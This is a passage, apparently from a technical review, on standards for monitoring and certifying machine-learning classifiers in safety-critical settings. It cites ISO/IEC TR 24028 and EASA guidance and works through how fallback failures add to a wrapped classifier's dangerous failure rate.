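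Khokhar and colleagues cite ISO/IEC TR 24028, an international technical report on trustworthy AI, as calling for diagnostic measures that handle abnormal behaviour and bring the system to a secure state. This covers both detecting a problem and responding to it. For aviation, Dario and colleagues cite guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency on defining the conditions in which a machine-learning component should work. They note that monitors for these conditions mostly follow explicit rules, which engineers can verify and certify. SPROUT's trained adjudicator would be harder to certify. None of these papers mentions a legal or technical standard that requires several uncertainty measures or sets a maximum rejection rate.

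Khokhar and colleagues also state that developers of a critical component should prove that its probability of failure stays below a set limit. For a wrapped classifier, this proof has to include the fallback. Suppose the residual error is 0.01%, the wrapper rejects 12% of inputs, and the fallback fails dangerously in 0.1% of those cases. The fallback then adds 0.012%, which is more than half of all dangerous failures.
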